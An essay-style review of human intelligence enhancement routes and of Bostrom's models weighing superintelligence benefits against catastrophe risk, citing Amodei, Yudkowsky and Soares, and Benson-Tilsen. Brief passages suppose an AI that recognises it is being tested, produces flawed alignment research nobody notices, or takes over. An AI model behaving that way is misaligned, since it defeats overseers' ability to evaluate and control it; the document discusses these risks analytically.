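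Each additional embryo to choose from adds less to the expected gain. With Herasight's predictor, going from 2 embryos to 10 adds 4.4 IQ points, and going from 10 to 100 adds another 4.4. Individual results also vary widely around the average because of chance. If ordinary siblings' scores correlate at about 0.5, a child chosen for an expected gain of 7 points would outscore an unselected sibling only about 70 percent of the time.

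Real patients would gain much less than 7 points. Gwern puts the median number of embryos at around five, and some of those do not survive freezing, fail to implant or miscarry. Using data on two groups of IVF patients and what was known about genetics in 2016, he estimated realistic gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points. Herasight's larger spread would raise these to about 0.9 and 1.6. Better AI cannot do much about this, because patients have too few healthy embryos.

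Embryo selection may be better at preventing illness than at raising intelligence. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selection on a continuous trait such as intelligence has limited use, but describes studies in which choosing the embryo at lowest risk of a disease cut the relative risk by up to about half with some current scores. Parents who select for intelligence alone give up some of that benefit, and may also select for an unwanted trait that shares genes with intelligence. A woman who could conceive without IVF would also have to go through hormone treatment and egg collection.

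### Repeated selection and gene editing

Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have a significant but limited effect, and much larger changes if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then produce hundreds of embryos from a skin sample. It could also select the best embryo, turn its cells into new eggs and sperm, combine those with others, and select again. *Iterated embryo selection* reports that this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations in much less than one human generation.

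The gain from one round of selection can't simply be multiplied by the number of rounds, because each round uses up some of the variation that selection works on. The predictor also becomes less accurate, since many of the variants it uses are only near the ones that affect intelligence, and repeated genetic mixing separates them. Researchers built the predictor from people in the ordinary range of intelligence, so they have no data on whether the effects keep adding up far beyond it. The main technical obstacle is still making the eggs and sperm. Gwern warned that there was no cost curve to extrapolate and that it could take decades.

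Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, typically with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. No one has shown that it can raise human intelligence. Editing needs more knowledge than selection does, because changing a variant that merely sits near the one that affects intelligence does nothing. It also needs many edits. In an invented example, each edit carries a 0.5 percent chance of serious damage elsewhere in the genome, and each edit to a correct target adds 0.2 points. Fifty edits would then add 10 points if all the targets were correct, or about 3 if only a third were, with a 22 percent chance of damage either way. Editing would therefore have to be extremely safe before it could compete with selection. Descendants would also inherit any mistake. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight thinks that making many edits at once may be "quite a few years away", according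 to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

AI could help most by finding the right targets. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, for instance, predicts how changing a DNA sequence affects the activity of nearby genes. Such predictions could narrow thousands of candidate variants to a list short enough for a laboratory to test in cells.

### Changing or copying an adult brain

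A method that works on adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* lists a proposal to edit genes in adults' brains, along with speculation about problem-solving implants. A gene editor would have to cross the blood-brain barrier and reach a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Even then, the edits might have little effect, because many of the genes linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is forming. Existing editors can also provoke immune reactions or cut DNA in the wrong place, and nobody can reverse an edit to a neuron.

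The lack of data may be a bigger problem than delivery. Researchers base embryo scores on the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people, which let them estimate which variants matter. No comparable data exist on altering genes in adults. To collect them, researchers would have to treat volunteers, wait months or years for any change to show, and account for people getting better at intelligence tests with practice.

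Whole brain emulation is further off. It would require scanning every relevant connection in a brain, modeling how each one behaves, and running the result on a computer. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. AI software traced the cells through millions of microscope images, and people then spent years correcting its errors. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. A wiring diagram also leaves out how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with learning. Scanning at that level of detail currently requires slicing a dead brain, so the original person would not survive the procedure. A working emulation could immediately be more capable than the original person by running faster.

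### The steps AI can shorten

The routes differ most in how long a treated person waits.

| Route | Wait before the person is more able | What AI can shorten | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | Hours | Finding and designing compounds | Trials of long-term use |
| Electrical stimulation | Minutes to days | Fitting the current to each brain | Checking that gains last |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Weeks, for patients; unknown for healthy people | Decoding signals, designing hardware | Surgery and years of follow-up |
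| Embryo selection | About 20 years | Predicting traits from DNA | Pregnancy and childhood |
| Germline editing | About 20 years | Finding targets, designing editors | Childhood, and follow-up of descendants |
| Gene editing in adults | Unknown, perhaps years | Designing ways into the brain | Trials of a permanent change |
| Whole brain emulation | None, once a copy runs | Tracing scans, modelling neurons | Building scanners, testing the copy |

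AI has already sped up the design of ordinary drugs. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target and a molecule for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and had a candidate ready for the final laboratory tests in about 18 months. In 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported on a trial of the drug, rentosertib, in 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was small and mainly tested safety, but it is good evidence that AI can find a drug that works in people. The project began around 2019, so by 2025 testing had taken longer than design.

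In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed trials of many AI-discovered drugs. In the first phase, which mostly checks safety, 80 to 90 percent passed, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, no better than usual, though only a handful had got that far. One reading is that AI had become good at designing safe molecules before anyone understood the diseases much better. The biology of intelligence is even less well understood than that of these diseases.

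Suppose a new enhancement drug would normally need four years of laboratory work and seven years of trials and review. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did the laboratory work instantly, the drug would still take seven years instead of eleven. AI could also increase the number of good drugs that are approved by supplying better candidates for the trials, but this wouldn't make any one drug arrive sooner.

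Trials can go faster than usual. Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus was so widespread that the trial could count infections within months. A supporter of the third premise can fairly say that much of the usual delay comes from money and paperwork, but even in this case testing took more than a hundred times as long as design.

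An enhancer would lack most of these advantages. Its users would be healthy, so regulators would tolerate far less harm. By the 3/*n* rule, researchers would need about 3,000 volunteers with no cases among them to rule out a serious side effect that strikes one person in a thousand. AI can help find the volunteers, and a rich sponsor can treat them all at once, but if the side effect takes ten years to appear, the trial must last at least that long. Researchers sometimes replace a slow outcome with a quick one, such as a blood test that predicts later disease, and AI may find better tests of this kind. But for a new type of treatment, they can't be sure the quick measure predicts the slow outcome until they have seen the slow outcome at least once.

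Embryo selection avoids part of this problem because researchers can test the predictor on living adults instead of waiting for selected children to grow up. But an embryo selected in 2027 still won't become an adult until the late 2040s, however capable AI is by then. This delay matters a great deal to anyone hoping that enhanced people will help make AI safe.

### Whether specialised AI would be enough

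Most of the AI in these examples is specialised. A polygenic predictor finds statistical patterns in DNA, a decoder turns brain signals into letters, and AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins so that chemists can design drugs to fit them. None of these systems designs its successor, and people can improve all of them without anything close to full recursive self-improvement.

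Several routes need something other than more intelligence. Embryo predictors improve mainly when researchers get DNA and reliable test scores from more people. IVF patients need more eggs. Neuralink needs participants and years of follow-up. Speeding up one step can also move the bottleneck to another. Anthropic says that a project using Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in its first weeks, and that the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Similarly, if AI produced many more promising drug candidates, hospitals probably couldn't test them all quickly.

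The best argument against relying on specialised AI is that it learns from examples, and the methods that promise the most lack them. No treatment has raised an adult's intelligence by 15 points, and no dataset contains the recipe for turning a human skin cell into a healthy egg. Developing these methods requires general research ability, which means being able to form a theory, choose an experiment, work out why it failed and try another, drawing on several fields at once. A system with far more of this ability than any human scientist might find a method for adults that nobody has thought of, which would avoid the 20-year wait that makes the genetic routes look slow.

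How much AI would speed up this work depends on whether a better researcher needs fewer experiments. If a method for adults took twelve year-long rounds of human testing, one after another, an AI that thought instantly but chose experiments no better than people do would still need twelve years. An AI that understood the brain well enough to succeed in four rounds would need only four years. Superintelligence would help enhancement most if it could learn a lot from little data, which is hard to do with a brain that nobody can safely experiment on.

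General research ability also doesn't have to come from AI that builds its own successors. Developers could stop at roughly the present level, or improve models slowly with people in charge of each step, and use the models for biology research. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities stay where they are. Stopping or slowing down could delay cures and enhancements, because present models are weakest at choosing which problems to work on, a skill that unexplored fields demand. This concern has some force for adult gene editing and whole brain emulation, but much less for embryo selection or the implants now in trials, where even a superintelligent designer would have to wait for patients' results and for children to grow up.

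## Whether the benefits justify the risk of catastrophe

The fourth premise is that the benefits of self-improving AI outweigh the risk and that no safer route offers them. Someone who holds this view can accept that the AI might kill everyone and still want to build it. Much of the dispute is about whose benefit should count. The kind of benefit matters just as much, because a cure for ageing and a better memory justify very different levels of risk.

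### The promise of cures and better minds

The best-known account of the gains is *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2024). He expects powerful AI to cure most diseases, lengthen lives, treat mental illness and improve people's baseline cognition. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood quotes in his notes on the essay, Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years in one, and these two views are consistent only if progress is slow in the first years.

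Amodei's forecasts have since become more specific about diseases, though not about dates. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In a November video for investors, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Financial Express, *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*). He added that companies must get the risks right. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals called such predictions "complete BS" (NDTV Profit, *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*), and others in the industry point out that trials take years.

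Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, quotes another recent video in which Amodei says it might take five, ten or fifteen years and that he doesn't know exactly. Torres thinks the talk of cures is marketing and that the real aim is to replace the human condition with a "posthuman" one. As evidence, Torres cites a passage about "biological freedom" in Amodei's 2024 essay, which says that people will have full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. Amodei published that passage, so he hasn't hidden the idea. But Torres is right to separate the two benefits, because someone who would accept a small danger to everyone for a cancer cure might not accept it for the ability to choose their body.

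In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is more troubled by how Amodei treats the danger. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes many ways in which AI could go terribly wrong, but he is sceptical of the instrumental-convergence argument for expecting AI to seek power. He thinks people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often such neat arguments prove wrong. Häggström accepts that real systems are messy, but says that if Amodei has learned from experience that this messiness will work out well for humanity, he should publicly explain why.

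### A threshold for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much risk gains of this size would justify for people alive now. He does not regard a world without superintelligence as safe, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The patient may die during the operation, but without it the disease will soon kill them.

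His first model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. A single launch is a simplification, since companies would probably release such systems gradually. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. If a death rate stays constant, average remaining life is one divided by that rate, so a rate of 2.5 percent gives 40 years. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch.

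Without a launch, a person can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. With one, there is a probability x that everyone dies at once, and a probability 1 − x that each person can expect q₁/m₁. Launching therefore gives more quality-adjusted years on average if

**(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀**

Dividing both sides by q₁/m₁ and rearranging gives the highest risk worth taking:

**x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)**

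Bostrom takes 40 years as the average remaining life, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, the limit on x is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If a successful launch raised average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life also became twice as good, these limits would rise to 98.6 and 67 percent.

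Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The threshold shows which option gives more expected years of life, but people can care about other things. It also compares launching now with never launching, which makes launching now look better than it would if compared with a later, safer launch.

### What people gain by waiting

In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while the death rate stays the same. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would lose as many lives as it saved. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year cuts it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also loses about 2 percent of people.

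The table gives the best wait in this model, with 1,400 years as the prize.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the risk of catastrophe starts high and safety research lowers it slowly but steadily. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The figures are averages, but an old or sick person has more reason than a young one to want an early launch.

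One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the harm of waiting. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but most people die in old age. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites amount to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, so in the first years of a delay people would die at less than a third of the rate in his model. With 0.75 percent in his formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, which shortens the wait a little, but it would still be closer to a decade than to a few months.

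Discounting also makes a large difference, since many people care less about a benefit the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. Bostrom adds the discount rate to the death rate, which reduces the value of 1,400 years to about 33 present years and the value of the ordinary 40 years to 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one.

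Risk aversion matters too. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, although their expected number of years would be the same as if they declined. Bostrom models this aversion by raising the total value of a life to the power of 0.74, a figure based on health economics, so that twice as much life is worth only about 1.7 times as much.

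His formulas give these limits for launching now rather than never:

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Discounted, and life after launch is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with risk aversion | 61% |

These risks are still very high, but the drop from 97 to 44 percent comes entirely from how much a person today cares about the distant future, on which reasonable people differ. A higher discount rate can instead favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be very much better, because impatient people want that life sooner.

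### A short pause once the capability exists

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, then 25 percent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. The risk falls by nearly half over those first 1.3 years.

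A fairly short pause at that stage therefore provides most of the benefit. If the capability existed today, and discounting, quality and risk aversion were the same as in the last row of the table, the best pause would be about four months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If decision-makers could also speed up the earlier stage, it would often be best to do so and reach the productive months sooner. After a 1.3-year pause, a risk that started at 50 percent would still be about 26 percent.

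This is the closest Bostrom comes to supporting the proposal, and it depends heavily on the early burst of safety research. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect less from that burst, since AI could produce convincing alignment research with errors that nobody notices. Self-improvement also complicates the pause, which works only if the system stays roughly the same while researchers study it. If the system keeps designing better successors, the researchers' results may soon apply to a system that nobody uses any more. So the advice might justify moving quickly up to the capability, but developers would have to halt full recursive self-improvement during the pause.

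In another version of the model, researchers don't know the risk and have to run tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, where the capability arrives in five years, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. Real tests would help less if the system recognised that it was being tested.

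Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less careful developers. If chips kept improving in the meantime, AI might leap ahead once the pause ended.

### Enhancement without longer life

Almost all of these figures assume that AI would greatly lengthen life. The same formula can be used to value enhancement that doesn't. Suppose AI made an average person's remaining 40 years 10 percent better without adding more years. Those 40 years would be worth 44 years of present quality, so the highest risk worth taking would be 1 − 40/44, or about 9 percent.

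Slower methods might bring the same improvement. If they took 20 years, a person could expect 20 ordinary years and 20 improved ones without any launch, worth 20 + 22 = 42 ordinary years. The launch would then add the equivalent of only two ordinary years, so the limit would fall to 1 − 42/44, or about 4.5 percent. This assumes that everyone has exactly 40 years left. With Bostrom's constant death rate, more of the expected years come after the twentieth, so the limit is about 3.6 percent.

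The 10 percent improvement is an invented figure, and an enthusiast might call it too low. Enhancement that made every remaining year twice as good would justify a risk of up to 50 percent, or 25 percent if the same improvement was coming in 20 years anyway. But no existing method comes close to that, and Chalmers doubted that the capacity for happiness grows with intelligence as the capacity for science does. Without a huge improvement in the quality of life, only life extension would justify a very high risk. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten should, by Bostrom's arithmetic, accept that risk for an undiscounted 1,400 years of life but refuse it for the 10 percent improvement.

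Enhancement alone also gives much less reason to hurry. With a year's delay, each person would lose the equivalent of a tenth of a year of life. Since 44 years are at stake, each percentage point of risk is an expected loss of 0.44 years. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. In the earlier example, with 1,400 years at stake, a year's delay had to lower the risk by 2 points.

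Embryo selection and germline editing would not improve the abilities of anyone alive today, though they might please parents, so a calculation that counts only living people can leave them out. A supporter could count the benefits to children not yet conceived, but would then also have to count all the people who would never exist if the launch went wrong, a group that could be vastly larger.

### Whether success would bring very long lives

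If the argument for launching depends mostly on longer life, it matters how likely a successful launch is to provide it. Bostrom thinks 1,400 years is a cautious figure, because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections, and he gives the 60-year case for readers who doubt that anyone will cure ageing. But the 1,400-year case accounts only for the risk that the launch kills everyone. An aligned superintelligence might still fail to stop ageing in people who are already old, or take too long to do so.

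Suppose people who survived the launch had only a 10 percent chance of living another 1,400 years and otherwise lived their usual 40. They could expect 176 years on average, and the highest justifiable risk would still be 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, it would be 25 percent. Many people distrust arguments that use a small chance of an enormous benefit to justify a large risk. Discounting future years also weakens this argument a great deal. At 3 percent a year, the 10 percent chance of a very long life would justify a risk of only about 7 percent.

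Success might also go badly for most people. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that Bostrom had left out outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people aligning AI to themselves and keeping everyone else in permanent servitude. Others doubted that the powerful would have a motive to do this. If it did happen, longer lives would count against the launch, because people would suffer for 1,400 years instead of 40.

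### Future generations

Bostrom's threshold follows from the person-affecting view, which judges an outcome by what it does for people who exist now. More than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made the best-known argument for putting safety first. That argument used the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist. He began with the loss caused by delay, which seems to favour speed. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives.

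But the settlements could last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible lives that extinction would. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. At that rate, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

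Even the impersonal view does not favour waiting for ever, since a war or an engineered plague might destroy civilisation first. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 0.1 percent a year and a successful launch would remove it. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, when the AI risk is just under 1 percent. Bostrom's person-affecting model gives eight months for the same AI risk. Most of the difference arises because only his model counts the deaths of people now alive during the wait as a harm.

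The 2026 paper surprised many readers, but it does not contradict the earlier one. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because existing people would have to live long enough to benefit. Häggström still holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis while leaving the other half for a future that may never come. He fears policymakers will take the numbers literally, and that Bostrom can always answer that they were never his recommendations. In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks a more complicated ethics might give it some weight, which makes its consequences worth working out.

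### What existing people want

A person-affecting view can count interests other than years of good life. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that love for one's children favours a later launch and love for one's parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world through better explanations and perhaps cognitive enhancement.

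He said only that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction. That answer is weaker, because people who exist now have that wish. Without it, a 20 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of one person in five, since a footnote in Bostrom's paper allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Both are terrible, but anyone who cares whether humanity continues should think the first is worse, because humanity would survive the second.

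It is hard to say how strongly people do care. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Oliver Habryka argued that the person-affecting reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on very slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments, too, give far more weight to their present citizens than to people who might live in future millennia. He is probably right, but a government that neglects the distant future may still be unwilling to risk human extinction.

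The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse the operation, and if it fails, only the patient dies. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. When Kulveit raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, much as a patient may want to know the odds before deciding. On that reading, people could use his calculation to help them decide whether to launch, but it would not entitle anyone to do so.

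### Whether the choice is now or never

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that people must choose between building superintelligence now and never building it. They would think it a great tragedy if humanity never built it, and Yudkowsky once wanted to build it as fast as possible. But they expect a rushed superintelligence to kill the sick and dying people it is supposed to save. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked those people whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

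Bostrom's later models allow for delay, so the objection applies fully only to his first one. The deeper disagreement is about how large the risk is. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone. If the initial risk is 95 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's second model gives a wait of more than 15 years.

They also propose other ways to help people who are dying now. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines can advance without superintelligence, and narrowly focused AI can speed up the research. For people who will die before the treatments arrive, they recommend preserving the brain after death, in the hope that later medicine can revive the person. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing preservation methods already work, but hardly anyone uses them. Nobody has revived a preserved person, so patients who rely on this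 are gambling too, but they put no one else at risk.

Ordinary research and specialised AI have better evidence behind them than superintelligence does. Insilico's lung drug came from specialised AI, and according to Mion, Claude has discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. These are much smaller achievements than ending ageing would be. Repairing old bodies or changing adult brains may still take more general research ability, which is the best reason to think superintelligence would give people something they could not otherwise have for a long time.

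A middle course would be to develop advanced AI but stop short of superintelligence. The AI Amodei has in mind may fit this description, since he calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which suggests millions of minds at about the level of the best human scientists. If such AI could deliver the century of progress in biology in a decade that he envisions, people would get most of the promised cures without going further. However, Häggström understands Amodei to expect this AI to come from recursive self-improvement, and stopping that process at the level of a genius could be much harder than never starting it.

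Medical progress without superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before anyone launched superintelligence, the best pause in his main example would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years for an initial risk of 50 percent, and from 6.3 to 18 years for 80 percent. He also suggests that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years, since most of them could expect to live to see it.

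## Whether to enhance people first, build the AI first, or do both together

A pause of several decades before superintelligence would leave time to enhance the people who have to deal with it. Some writers would use that time to produce researchers smart enough to solve alignment. Others would build a safe AI first and let it develop the enhancements. Still others propose improving people and AI in alternating steps, or joining the two with brain implants. The order is hard to choose because people may need to be smarter to make AI safe, but may need a safe AI to become much smarter.

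### Smarter people before smarter AI

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people could solve alignment in principle, but that today's researchers are poor judges of their own ideas. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that whether researchers believe they have solved the problem is only weakly related to whether they have. They compare this with alchemy. Someone who knows how to turn lead into gold, using nuclear physics, should be in a noticeably different state of mind from someone who merely thinks they know, yet the alchemists reliably fooled themselves. Their mistakes did little harm, but a team that is wrong about a superintelligence may not get a second try, so it would have to know that its method works before using it.

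Their example is Einstein, who found general relativity by thinking hard about a small amount of evidence, long before clocks in satellites could test it. They hope that people somewhat smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting bad ideas to work.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather trust enhanced researchers than an AI of similar ability, because the researchers would have ordinary human brains and emotions, and so roughly the same basic motives as everyone else. Other people could also usually follow their reasoning. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that others would have some chance of telling which of the researchers are kind. The researchers would need only enough ability to design a superintelligence that they understood, without becoming superintelligent themselves.

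The plan begins with a halt to AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan cannot run alongside an AI race, because even people much smarter than Einstein probably could not solve alignment in six years with competitors close behind. They want the leading AI companies shut down, and then want many enhanced researchers to work on alignment for years or decades. They would allow AI that specialises in biotechnology to help. They are very uncertain that the plan would succeed and recommend exploring others as well.

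There is little evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's hope about better judgement. In 2012, the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether people who score higher on cognitive tests are better at seeing their own biases. They were not, and if anything were slightly more inclined to think that bias affects other people more than themselves. Most of the participants were students, so the study cannot show what happens beyond Einstein's level. But the hope depends on self-knowledge improving sharply somewhere above the range that anyone has tested.

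### Whether more intelligence lowers the danger

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) made a broader case for human intelligence amplification (HIA), by which he means a large increase, perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points. His main argument is that helping takes more understanding than harming. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, developers can build powerful AI by trial and error, while alignment may allow only one attempt. Extra intelligence should therefore help most with alignment.

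He also expects that making people smarter would weaken the motive to rush AI. If millions of geniuses were already working on cancer and ageing, fewer people would want to risk building an AI to do it. Some heads of AI laboratories might see the danger more clearly if they were smarter. Others would find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were obviously more able than they were.

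Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues the opposite. He doesn't believe every objection in it, but says some give him pause. One objection relies on a distinction between "Red" AI research, which scales up proven ideas in huge training runs, and "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Smarter people would speed up Blue research more, because it depends more on hard thinking. Governments would also find it harder to stop, since it needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. Smarter people would help regulation less, because it depends on slowly persuading voters and politicians who are already adults and would mostly remain unenhanced.

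The second part also undermines the argument about surgeons. Alignment may need more thought than capability research, but it may also be harder for new people to contribute to. Experiments on present systems reveal less about the hard problems, and each newcomer has to learn why earlier approaches failed. In capability research, thousands of fairly clever people can work in parallel and combine their results. Modestly enhancing a large population might therefore speed up AI, while alignment would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary people.

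Even if enhancement sped up AI development and alignment research equally, that would not be enough to solve alignment in time. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is 10 years away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, the AI arrives in 5 years and the solution in 15. The solution comes first only if enhancement speeds up alignment more than three times as much as it speeds up AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid this problem by stopping capability research altogether, so the halt matters more to their plan than any particular method of enhancement.

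Benson-Tilsen's general reply is that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, fixing society is another hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true, but someone could use the same reply to excuse almost any harm that enhancement caused.

Intelligence may also grow without wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A commenter on his post points out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 but almost none work on reducing the risk from AI, and infers that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. This isn't strong evidence, because almost nobody of any IQ works on AI risk. A better test would be whether people with higher IQs are more likely to work on it.

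### Whether there is enough time

Embryo selection and germline editing take about 20 years to produce an adult. In *FAQ*, a 2026 post on whether that is too slow, Benson-Tilsen concedes that they are almost useless if AI capable of taking over arrives within 15 years. But he doesn't think anyone should be sure that it will, and he calculates the value of speeding up enhancement given that it might not.

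Let *h* be the yearly chance that such AI arrives, given that it hasn't yet. The chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and more funding would let them do it in year 40. The funding saves the world if the AI arrives between those two dates, which has a probability of (1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰. The rows for 5 and 10 percent are Benson-Tilsen's examples, and the other two are calculated with his formula.

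| Chance of arrival each year | Half the chance falls within | No such AI after 40 years | Catastrophe averted by finishing in year 40 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 45% | 8.2 percentage points |
| 5% | 14 years | 13% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| 30% | 2 years | Under 0.0001% | Practically none |

Someone who thinks the last row is probably right still has some reason to invest. If that person gives the 30 percent row a four-in-five chance of being correct and the 2 percent row a one-in-five chance, the expected gain is about 1.6 points, nearly all of it from the 2 percent row. The calculation assumes that enhanced people would certainly make the world safe. If they had only a one-in-five chance of doing so, every gain in the table would be a fifth as large.

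Pausing AI development gives human enhancement more time, and Benson-Tilsen notes that finishing enhancement a year sooner helps as much as extending the pause by a year. In *New cause area*, he puts a pause first but adds that "you still need an out", meaning a lasting solution that makes it safe to end the pause.

The pauses under discussion are too short to enhance people first. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 would be about 13 by then. The stronger genetic methods don't exist yet. One participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that between $200 million and $1 billion might make them technically possible in five to ten years, so the first people born using them would reach adulthood in the 2050s. Another guesses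 that the whole process would take 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone tried larger changes.

Methods for adults would avoid that wait, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop them. Without such a project, he expects adult methods to take decades too. Experiments are slow, adult brains are less flexible than children's, and people may need years to develop new ways of thinking even after a treatment has worked. Increasing the number of electrodes in an implant tenfold might take several years of research, and a useful implant might need several such increases.

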